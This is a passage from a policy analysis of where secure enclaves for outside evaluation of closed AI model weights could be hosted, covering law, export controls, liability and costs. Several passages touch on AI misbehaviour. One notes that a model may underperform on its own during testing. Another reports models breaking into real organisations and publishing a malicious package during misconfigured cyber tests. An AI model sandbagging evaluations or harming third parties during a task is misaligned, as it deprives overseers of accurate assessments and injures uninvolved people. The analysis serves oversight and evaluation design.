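The ratings give the claim some support. Running the infrastructure carries a lower theft risk than reading the weights directly, and an enclave is meant to let the operator do the first without the second. But infrastructure access is the only kind in the matrix with a rating for every risk, and Hurel and colleagues describe it as the hardest to detect and revoke.

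The paper rates access that a developer lends to an outside evaluator, and it calls the ratings "merely indicative". A host is in a stronger position than a visiting evaluator, because the evaluator's login can expire while the host still owns the building.

The matrix also shows the imbalance that Bucknall and colleagues describe. None of its risk categories covers an evaluator's questions leaking to the developer, and the accompanying list of safeguards makes the developer responsible for every technical control. Those choices make sense if the aim is to reassure developers enough to open their models, but they are less suitable for an enclave where the evaluator also needs protection from the developer.

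### Who chooses what the enclave tests

Somebody has to decide the scope of a test before it begins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the developer and the evaluators agree beforehand on access to systems, information and staff, so that the developer is less likely to restrict the evaluators once they find something worrying. Logs can then show whether the evaluators went beyond the agreement. These measures protect both sides during the review, but an evaluator with little bargaining power may have to accept a narrow scope from the start, and attestation will prove only that it ran the narrow test as agreed.

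The developer also supplies the model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer may have a reason to submit one version for testing and sell another, since the most commercially useful version may not do best in an audit. They suggest giving every version an identification number that reveals nothing about it. An enclave's fingerprint of the weights could serve as that number.

Someone could confirm that customers use the same version by comparing this fingerprint with one taken from the public model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers the simpler method of repeating some of the tests through the public interface after release and checking whether the model behaves similarly. This needs no cooperation from the host, but it reveals those questions to the developer, so an evaluator should keep a separate set for this check.

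Neither method can show whether the test brought out the model's full ability. The developer may have supplied a version built to do badly, or the model may underperform on its own. An evaluator can look for either problem by retraining the model or reading its activations, but the developer would again have to agree to a broader scope.

### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Britain has tried outside control of a company's own testing site. In 2010 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the centre's staff had British security clearances. They examined the source code and hardware of equipment that Huawei sold to British networks. An oversight board, set up in 2014 and led by a senior government cybersecurity official, reported on the work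 every year.

The centre was willing to criticise its owner. The oversight board's 2019 report described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. The government's cybersecurity experts did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them, but poor code gives any attacker more ways in. Auditors also examined the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concerns. A company can therefore own and fund a centre that reports harsh findings about it, provided that others vet the staff and supervise the work.

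The board still said it could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. One reason was that the centre could not reliably confirm that the source code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished programs was too disorderly for the centre to reproduce the programs and compare them. Google's enclave had a similar weakness in the Gemini evaluations. Good staff and a strong board could not make up for this weakness in Banbury or in a developer-hosted enclave. The developer would have to provide reproducible software and a way to check that the tested weights are the ones in use.

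The board could not make Huawei fix the defects, and in 2019 it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. It still had influence because ministers and network companies could stop buying the equipment. In July 2020 the government ordered Huawei's equipment removed from British 5G networks by the end of 2027, although the immediate reason was that American sanctions had made the company's future chip supply uncertain. A board that supervised an enclave at Halden would need similar pressure behind it, such as a licensing law or large customers who refused to buy a model without the board's report.

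## Who carries the legal exposure

Huawei owned both the centre in Banbury and the code examined there, so a leak would have harmed mainly Huawei. Most enclaves, however, would put a developer's weights in another body's building, so the law has to determine who bears the loss if something goes wrong. American law matters most because most of the leading developers are American.

### Whether weights stay a trade secret in other hands

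The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court when someone steals it or discloses it without permission. To qualify as a trade secret, the information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The weights of a leading closed model easily meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on the developer's conduct, including its choice of host.

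A trade secret stays protected when its owner shares it with someone who has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses its property right by disclosing a secret to people who have no such duty. The owner of the weights therefore needs, at minimum, a confidentiality agreement with the host and everyone who enters the enclave.

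How much protection is "reasonable" depends on the stakes. In a 1991 case under Illinois law, Rockwell, which made printing presses, had given drawings of its parts to outside manufacturers under confidentiality agreements and had not always got them back. A lower court threw out its trade secret claim, but the federal appeals court revived it, reasoning that owners need not pay for perfect security and that a jury should weigh the cost of each precaution against its benefit. That reasoning justifies expensive precautions for weights that cost billions of dollars to produce.

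No official checklist exists for enclaves. Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls. They base these on principles such as giving each person the least access the work requires and ending it on a fixed date. A court could reasonably use such a list as a benchmark. Reuters found that stricter measures were under discussion, such as having a developer's staff watch evaluators at work. These would also help to prove reasonable care, but the statute does not require them.

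The developer's own premises pose the fewest problems under this test. Cloud providers already hold closed weights under contract, and a weapons laboratory could easily prove that its premises are secure. A safety institute would need a written confidentiality agreement and a secure site. The risk is greatest with a poorly protected nonprofit, because a thief's lawyer could argue that the developer was careless to send its weights there.

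The Act also treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret. A white-box evaluator who reconstructed part of a model from its activations might rely on that exception, unless a contract prohibited reverse engineering.

European law is similar. The EU's trade secrets directive requires "reasonable steps", and Britain kept the same test after leaving the EU.

### Requests and orders for what a host holds

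Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to request records held by public bodies, but not those held by a developer, a cloud company or an ordinary nonprofit. A government grant does not change that in the United States. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court refused access to the raw data of a federally funded diabetes study because no federal agency had obtained it. But a nonprofit that rents space from a public university should check the state's records law. NDIF, for example, runs on machines at the University of Illinois.

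CAISI is part of a federal agency, so the Freedom of Information Act applies to it. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from others. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to as well. Another law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

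Those protections would almost certainly cover weights. They cover test results less well, because CAISI's staff produce the results rather than obtain them from the developer. A cooperative research agreement like the one CAISI signed with OpenMined helps because the law lets a federal laboratory protect some results of joint research for up to five years.

National laboratories are a more complicated case because private contractors run most of them for the Department of Energy. Each laboratory's contract determines which records belong to the government and are therefore subject to the Act. If the enclave is on a classified network, a separate exemption protects any properly classified information.

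Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers both AISI and the University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI. The Act's exemption for trade secrets requires officials to weigh the public interest in disclosure. The exemption for information given in confidence is stronger and would probably protect weights. The university could also argue that it held the weights only on the developer's behalf, in which case the right of access would not apply to them.

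In the European Union, officials can refuse to disclose information if doing so would harm commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. This should include outside experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. Authorities may demand only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

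Courts can order private hosts to hand over material, even though freedom-of-information law does not apply to them. A company suing Halden, the imaginary developer, could subpoena the cloud company or nonprofit that holds Halden's weights. The host could ask the judge to cancel the subpoena or restrict who sees the material. A large cloud company has lawyers who do this regularly, while a small nonprofit might need Halden to pay its legal costs.

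Orders can also cross borders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud provider within American jurisdiction must produce customer data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Since August 2026, prosecutors in most EU countries have been able to send similar orders directly to providers that serve the EU. An enclave limits what such orders can achieve, because if Halden alone holds the key, the cloud provider can hand over only an encrypted file and the prosecutor has to pursue Halden.

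| Host | Freedom-of-information request | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not covered | Can defend its own secrets |
| Commercial cloud | Not covered | Well equipped to resist, but exposed to orders from several countries |
| Nonprofit | Not covered, unless a public body holds its records | Exposed, and may lack money for lawyers |
| Safety institute | Covered, with strong exemptions for weights and weaker ones for findings | Private litigants usually have to go through the agency's own procedure |
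| National laboratory | Covers the government's records, with an added exemption for classified ones | Much the same, though its contractor can receive orders too |

### Whether weights are a controlled export

For most of 2025 and 2026, it was unclear whether American export rules covered model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, keeps a numbered list of items that need a licence. In January 2025 it added entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme that mostly concerned chips.

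The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, two days before companies had to comply, but the announcement did not repeal it. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised that the original rule remained legally in force and that the government has five years to pursue violations.

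BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS removed a related provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad. Closed weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the list. A developer that sent covered weights abroad before November may still have some legal exposure, though it would be awkward for the government to prosecute a developer for relying on its own announcement.

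Exports of weights can be restricted even without a control-list entry. Other controls depend on who receives an item and why, and BIS can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence. The order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was such a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. Evaluators using the models that day would have had no time to prepare.

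The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a power to stop items reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet required a licence for every foreigner. The letter also treated access through an interface as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

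On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the wording, which removed the licence requirement for both models, including for "deemed export".

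A deemed export takes place when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending prompts is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. It accepts that direct access to weights probably is a release. Giving a foreign evaluator in San Francisco direct access to weights could therefore count as an export.

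American rules do not treat unclassified technology as exported when a company sends or stores it with strong end-to-end encryption, unless the company stores it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. But if the technology needs a licence, so does knowingly releasing the key that decrypts it. The legally important moment for an enclave is therefore probably when the key service releases the key.

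| Event | Probably an export or deemed export? |
|---|---|
| Halden stores encrypted weights in Britain and keeps the key | No, if the encryption meets the standard |
| The key service releases the key to an enclave in Britain | Yes |
| A foreign evaluator in the United States opens the weights | Yes |
| A foreign evaluator in the United States reads activations in an enclave | Unsettled |
| A foreign evaluator sends prompts | No under the older guidance, yes under the June letter |

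An export needs a licence only if some control applies to that item, destination, user or purpose, so the events marked "yes" may still be lawful without one. Activations are the hardest case. According to the essay, the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. An evaluator could argue that activations should be excluded too, since reconstructing weights from them would also be laborious. That argument would be weaker if the enclave let the evaluator take out enough data to make reconstruction easy.

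The essay also discusses a theory that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. An ordinary test is unlikely to produce such an answer, but a foreign evaluator who tries to extract weapons designs from a model is looking for one.

The developer, cloud provider, nonprofit and national laboratory face the same rules when a foreigner reads weights in the United States. The laboratory also has its own restrictions on foreign visitors. CAISI could avoid the issue by admitting only Americans. Sending weights to AISI in Britain would be an actual export. No list entry now requires a licence for that, but another letter could require one.

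The November rule, which concerns chips, requires a licence for data centres with a large amount of computing for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant exception to earlier advice that renting out computing power was outside the rules. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. One enclave would seldom reach it, but a cloud provider must also count its other customers from those countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, with an exception for American-owned users. Singapore's AI Safety Institute might therefore need American permission for the machines in its own enclave before it asked for any weights.

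### When weights disappear or a test escapes

If a host carelessly lets weights be stolen, the developer's claim against it rests mainly on their contract. Carelessness does not usually count as stealing a trade secret, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties who could have allocated the risk by contract. The developer can use trade secrets law against the thief, and against a buyer who knew or should have known that the weights were stolen.

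The contract will probably limit what the host owes. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A nonprofit that had rented an enclave for $30,000 could recover no more than that. A developer that spends billions with Amazon can negotiate a higher limit, but no cloud company is likely to guarantee the full value of a leading model.

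A nonprofit's promise to pay more would depend on its insurance. Cyber insurance policies often exclude the lost value of trade secrets, which here would be nearly the whole loss. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The nonprofit would need a policy written specifically for the enclave.

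The US government can afford a large loss, but the Antideficiency Act stops officials from promising money that Congress has not provided. CAISI therefore could not give a developer an unlimited guarantee without special authority. If the weights stay on the developer's premises, the developer bears any loss unless it can show that the evaluator caused it.

A test can also harm people who have no contract with anyone involved. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Irregular, a security contractor formerly called Pattern Labs, ran some of the tests. Anthropic's disclosure does not establish who is legally at fault.

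A victim of such a test could sue every organisation involved for negligence. The court would ask who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it. An operator that connects a test machine to the internet by mistake looks the most exposed, because an ordinary check would have caught the error. But a developer that knows its model is good at hacking and supplies it without its safeguards has to take some care over where it will run. A host that provides only the building and electricity has the best defence. The organisations can agree in advance that one will reimburse the others, but the victim could still sue them all.

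The main American computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a poor fit because it generally requires someone to access a computer intentionally, and the people involved in a misconfigured test may have believed the target was imaginary. A victim could still sue for negligence if it could prove damage that a court would compensate.

If a national laboratory hosted the enclave, the contractor that runs the laboratory would probably be the first defendant. If CAISI hosted it, the Federal Tort Claims Act would allow some negligence suits against the government, but not suits over decisions that involve policy judgement. A victim might win a suit because a technician ignored a written rule, but lose one about how much security the government decided to buy.

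### What protects an honest evaluator

Evaluators need protection too, because a developer that dislikes their findings could accuse them of breaking in or stealing secrets. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. An evaluator who uses an approved tool to investigate an awkward question is therefore fairly safe, but one who opens a forbidden folder is not. The contract should list exactly what the evaluator may open.

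Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only people who look for security flaws, and it isn't clear that a model's tendency to deceive users counts as one. A developer could remove the doubt by promising in the contract not to sue over agreed work done in good faith.

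The trade secrets law contains a narrower protection. An individual, whether an employee or an outside evaluator, can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability in order to report a suspected violation of law. The protection doesn't cover telling the press, and it helps little if the model is dangerous but nobody has broken the law. California's AI safety law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job concerns serious risks, so it probably excludes an evaluator who works for someone else.

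### Whether a government has to pay for weights it demands

The Fifth Amendment requires the American government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* applied this to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data in order to sell pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

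The Supreme Court held that the data was property, but that whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law promised confidentiality, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew the new terms and chose to submit data in exchange for permission to sell, so it had no claim.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, under which the Department of Energy could demand weights before deployment, looks like the second case, because the developer would know the terms and could decide not to deploy. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisins. It held that the government could not treat permission to sell an ordinary food as a special benefit for which growers had to give up part of their crop. A court would have to decide whether a leading AI model is more like a pesticide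 or an ordinary food. The dangers that justify testing support the comparison to a pesticide, though a developer would reply that most of its customers use the model for ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

Developers could also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could publish them if that might reduce health risks. The court found that the state would have destroyed valuable trade secrets without paying for them. An enclave reduces this problem because the developer loses much less if the government tests the weights and keeps them secret than if officials publish them or give them to a competitor.

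Inspecting the model on the developer's premises should be legally safer still. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, but it said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. A government that wants to avoid a compensation claim therefore has a reason to leave the weights there.

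### Where audit laws expect the work to happen

California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. It does not require an outside audit or specify who should host one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Under either law, a developer could use an enclave at any of the five hosts.

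The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, goes further. It would require developers of the largest models to have an independent audit every year of whether they followed their own safety frameworks, if they have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committee in July 2026. Like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

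Under the bill, giving a model to a third party mainly so that it can evaluate the model would not count as deploying it, so a developer could send weights to a nonprofit's enclave for a test without triggering the duties that come with a release. But any theft of weights would be a "critical safety incident", whereas California's equivalent definition covers a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

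The bill would also bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That would rule out Amazon or Google as Anthropic's auditor, but it would not stop them from owning the machines used in the audit. A licensed assessor would have to name its subcontractors in advance, and these might include a nonprofit that ran the enclave. The government could then check the nonprofit's qualifications before any weights moved.

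### One theft, two hosts

Suppose Halden sends an unreleased model to Millrace, an imaginary nonprofit that runs an enclave in a rented room. Ferry Lane, the evaluator, loads its 3,000 private prompts. A Millrace technician disables the check on outgoing data, copies the weights and prompts, and sells them to Corran, a rival developer. A criminal later gets the model from Corran and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.

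Halden would sue the technician and Corran for stealing a trade secret. If Corran knew what it was buying, Halden could recover its losses and Corran's profits, and the court could add up to twice that amount as a penalty. Corran would respond by criticizing Millrace's security and arguing that Halden had not taken reasonable measures to protect the secret. Even if Halden won, it might struggle to collect from a company abroad.

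Halden would also sue Millrace for breaking its contract. Suppose the loss is $2 billion and Millrace has $4 million in assets and $5 million in insurance. Halden would recover less than 0.5% of its loss, and Ferry Lane would claim part of the same money for its ruined test. Millrace could try to recover money from its landlord, but only if the room's security had failed and the lease allowed it. The foundation that funded the work would probably owe nothing, since it did not run the enclave.

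The hospital would probably pursue Halden, because Halden has the most money. Halden would argue that two crimes separated its decision from the harm. That is a good defence unless the hospital can show that Halden knew Millrace was badly protected and sent the model anyway.

Now suppose that the technician works for CAISI and the enclave is in a federal building.

| Claim | Against the nonprofit | Against the US government |
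|---|---|---|
| Halden, under the contract | Strong, but limited by Millrace's money | Possible only if the agreement allows money damages |
| Halden, for negligence | Uncertain, because the loss is financial | Probably barred if it attacks decisions about security policy |
| Ferry Lane, for its stolen prompts | Same as Halden's | Same as Halden's |
| The hospital, for negligence | Possible, if the theft made the attack foreseeable | Possible, but with the government's extra defences |

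The claims against the technician and Corran would stay the same. Halden would have a solvent host to sue but fewer ways to sue it, so the agreement it signed with CAISI before sending the weights would matter more than any argument it made afterwards. AISI would be easier to sue in some respects, because British law lets people bring contract and negligence claims against the government much as they would against a company.

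The government could also misuse the weights without any theft. If CAISI had promised to use them only for testing and then passed them to the Pentagon for military work, Halden could demand compensation under *Monsanto*. But Halden would find it hard to get a court order stopping the Pentagon, because the Supreme Court held in the same case that an owner who can sue for payment afterwards generally can't block the taking.

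## What each arrangement costs and who pays

Every enclave has running costs, including the majority that will never suffer a theft. Someone has to pay for the machines, the computing time lost to encryption, a secure room, specialist staff, legal agreements and the weeks when the equipment is idle. The machines are the easiest to price but are probably a small part of the total.

### How much encryption slows the work

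Encryption can raise the cost of white-box work by slowing it down. Pour Demain tested this with GLM-5.1 on a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, reading the model's activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI. The work took 33 to 38 per cent longer than on the same hardware without encryption, several times the usual slowdown. The figures come from McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, so an independent repeat would be useful.

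The extra delay arises because vllm-lens makes the server's main processor send more messages to the graphics processor. The enclave encrypts the traffic between the two, so each extra message adds delay. The graphics processor needs hundreds of instructions to produce one token. To save time, the software normally records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens copies out activations by running Python code at each layer, and a replay would skip that code, so the software has to turn the recording off and send each instruction separately.

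The published timings separate the two effects. They appear to come from a model other than GLM-5.1, because McCann-Sayles and Verma report GLM-5.1's slowdowns separately, as 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and 33.4 per cent with the tool.

| How the model ran | Without encryption | With encryption | Added by encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
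| Recording off, tool reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off the recording made the work about 3.5 times slower before any encryption was added. An evaluator using the same tool on a developer's own machines would have the same delay, so most of the slowdown comes from white-box work rather than from the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the software could keep the recording on for layers the evaluator isn't reading, which should reduce the slowdown from both.

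### Renting a server for four weeks

Suppose Halden's model has 744 billion weights, the same as GLM-5.1, and Ferry Lane wants to read its activations. At two bytes each, the weights take up 1,488 gigabytes, more than the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on eight H200s. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, which leaves room for the calculations. The example therefore assumes one byte per weight, and Pour Demain must have used a similarly compressed version to fit the model on eight processors.

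The bill is the number of processors times hours times hourly price times one plus the overhead. Assume that the work, including the tool, would take 500 hours without encryption. At GLM-5.1's overhead of 33.4 per cent it takes 667 hours, or almost four weeks. The median price of an H200 in November 2026 was $4.61 an hour, according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The bill is then:

8 × 500 × $4.61 × 1.334 ≈ $24,600

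Encryption accounts for about $6,200 of this. The tool accounts for another $13,200 if it slows Halden's model as much as it slowed the model in the timings.

Sarı found H200s listed at prices from $2.09 an hour to $13.78 an hour at Microsoft Azure, which would put the bill between $11,200 and $73,500. The index doesn't separate machines that can run an enclave from those that can't, and Halden might not trust the cheapest provider. Providers also sell spare capacity on this generation of processors at about 46 per cent off, but they can take it back at any time, and Ferry Lane would then have to check a new enclave and wait for Halden to load the weights again.

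Some cloud providers charge extra for encryption. At the rates for AMD machines in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing*, a server with 96 virtual processors and 2,000 gibibytes of memory would cost about $2 more an hour. If similar rates applied to a server with H200s, encryption would add about $1,300 to Ferry Lane's bill.

A larger model, with a trillion weights at two bytes each, would need 15 H200s. In practice that means two servers, which would cost about $49,000, assuming the link between them causes no delay. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 processors could hold the whole model in its 2,304 gigabytes of memory. At the median price of $9.32 per processor-hour, it would cost about the same for the same number of hours. If it can run as an enclave, it would also avoid the encrypted links between servers that Trask and colleagues have yet to build. But Sarı could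 confirm that only 10 per cent of B300 listings were available, so Ferry Lane might have trouble getting one in the week it needs.

### When buying becomes cheaper

Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2026) prices a server with eight H200s at $397,801.60, plus $9.80 an hour for maintenance, electricity, cooling and rack space. Lenovo calculates that buying pays for itself in 5.2 months compared with renting from Azure, but this assumes the server runs continuously. An enclave would often sit idle between evaluations, and most of its running costs would continue.

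A better comparison for an enclave spreads the server's cost over its lifetime. If the server lasts five years, has no resale value and costs the same to run whether or not anyone is using it, owning it costs about $165,400 a year. Dividing that by the hourly price of renting eight processors gives the hours of use a year above which buying is cheaper than renting.

| Rental price per processor-hour | Cost of renting for one evaluation | Yearly use at which buying is cheaper |
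|---|---|---|
| $2.09 (cheapest listing) | $11,200 | Never, since it would take more hours than there are in a year |
| $4.61 (median) | $24,600 | About 4,500 hours, or seven evaluations |
| $13.78 (Azure) | $73,500 | About 1,500 hours, or three evaluations |

The table assumes that rental prices stay the same for five years. The purchase price is also uncertain. Peterson (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 Price Comparison (November 2026)*, puts a similar server at around $300,000. That would lower the threshold at the median rental price to about 3,600 hours, or six evaluations.

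Lenovo sells servers, so it has a reason to make ownership look cheap. Its figures, which leave out staff costs, work out at $2.36 per processor-hour over five years of constant use. That is higher than the $1.22 to $2.05 in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, so Lenovo doesn't seem to have understated the cost of the hardware.

Renting looks better than buying for now, because outside white-box tests of closed models are still too rare to keep a server in use for half the year. Renting also lets evaluators switch to larger machines as models grow. A shared academic facility, such as a version of NDIF for closed models, could justify buying if it attracted as many users as NDIF does.

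### Guards, engineers and lawyers

The Gemini pilot shows that hardware may be a small part of an enclave's cost. The pilot ran on one Nvidia H100, which would have cost about $660 for a full week at November's median rental price of $3.92 an hour. But the paper on the pilot has 30 authors from five organisations, and its acknowledgements include engineering teams at Google DeepMind, Google Cloud, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. Their time must have cost far more than the processor. Some of that time was needed because this was the first attempt, so later evaluations should take less.

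No one has published a budget for a permanent enclave that holds closed weights. The example below is for a nonprofit that owns one server and runs seven evaluations a year. Only the first row is based on published prices. The other rows are guesses meant to show the relative sizes of the costs.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H200s | Lenovo's prices, spread over five years | $165,000 |
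| Four engineers and security specialists | $250,000 each | $1,000,000 |
| One guard on duty day and night | Five guards at $80,000 each | $400,000 |
| Legal agreements and code review | $50,000 per evaluation | $350,000 |
| Total | | $1,915,000 |

The server makes up about 9 per cent of the total cost. Even if the guesses for all the other costs are twice the true figures, its share is only 16 per cent. Anyone trying to make enclaves affordable should therefore start with standard contracts and reusable software rather than cheaper processors.

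Idle time is expensive mainly because the nonprofit still has to pay its guards and engineers. Each evaluation costs about $274,000 if there are seven a year, but about $833,000 if there are only two.

Starting an enclave brings extra costs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a pilot facility, but someone has to finish the software for white-box work first. Outside security reviews add to the cost. NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute took 100 person-days, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed rate of $2,000 a day.

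### How the bill changes with the host

The five hosts would not all have to buy the same things.

| Host | Machines | Building and guards | People | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has them, but gives up other uses | Already has them | Has engineers, but must supervise visitors | Little, because the machines go back to other work |
| Commercial cloud | Rents them out by the hour | Included in the price | Someone else must operate the enclave | Paid for by the cloud's other customers |
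| Nonprofit | Must rent or buy | A large new expense if it holds weights | Must recruit specialists | A serious cost unless it rents |
| Safety institute | May be able to use a public computer such as Isambard-AI | Needs a separate secure section | Must recruit on public salaries | A cost if nobody else can use the section |
| National laboratory | Already has them | Already has them | Has cleared staff, but evaluators may need clearances | Little, because its own scientists want the machines |

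The developer's premises are the cheapest place to put the machines, but working there can be expensive for evaluators. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years of work. At the salary assumed above, that costs $500,000, far more than renting a server for those four months at the median price.

A cloud is the cheapest choice for a small organisation that runs occasional tests. Specialist firms offer the same flexibility. Tinfoil, for example, charges by the hour for enclaves with their own processors. A national laboratory with spare computing time might add an enclave for less than anyone else, because the government already pays for its fences and guards.

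### What evaluators can afford

Some evaluators now have enough money for an enclave. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The imaginary nonprofit's yearly budget is less than 3 per cent of that. But METR plans to spend the money on other work, such as measuring what models can do on their own, evaluating monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

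A smaller budget can cover computing alone. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, received a $600,000 grant for computing, according to its *Support us* page. At the median price, that would rent a server with eight H200 GPUs continuously for 22 months.

Staff and guards are harder to afford. The hypothetical nonprofit's budget is nearly a third of what OpenMined received in 2024. The $9 million grant behind NDIF would cover that budget for less than five years if NDIF spent the grant on nothing else. AISI's £100 million in public funding could cover it easily, but must also fund AISI's research and testing.

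Many evaluation projects are much smaller. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, granted $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for work on whether models manipulate people. The two grants together would not pay for one evaluation at an enclave that ran only two a year. FAR.AI is developing its tests for a group that works for the European Union's AI Office. Founders Pledge says the office has a mandate to enforce the safety standards but lacks the capacity to do so. So a public body with strong legal powers may still depend on private donors for its tests.

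### Developer money

The developer is the most obvious party to pay, because it profits from the model and creates the risk. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money, and it acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund evaluators.

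Developer funding has advantages. It grows with the number of models that need testing, and it frees charities to spend their money on questions that no company wants to pay for. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. If evaluators had to fund themselves, small or new ones would have little chance of taking part.

An evaluator that needs the next contract may soften its findings or avoid awkward questions. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work under professional rules and public regulators that AI evaluators mostly lack. A developer can also choose the firm it expects to be most lenient, without asking that firm to change its findings.

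METR refuses payment for its risk assessments. *Why donate?* argues that independent funding lets METR choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. But refusing payment does not remove every kind of dependence. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Tom's Guide reported that when METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Whether an evaluator is paid does not settle how much control it has over its report, so publication rights need as much attention as money.

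Developer funding would be safer if the fee were fixed in advance and went to an independent body that chose the evaluator. The developer should also avoid being the one who rents the enclave, because whoever rents it can switch it off. The developer could give the same money to the evaluator or a neutral operator to rent it instead.

### Donors, taxpayers and a levy

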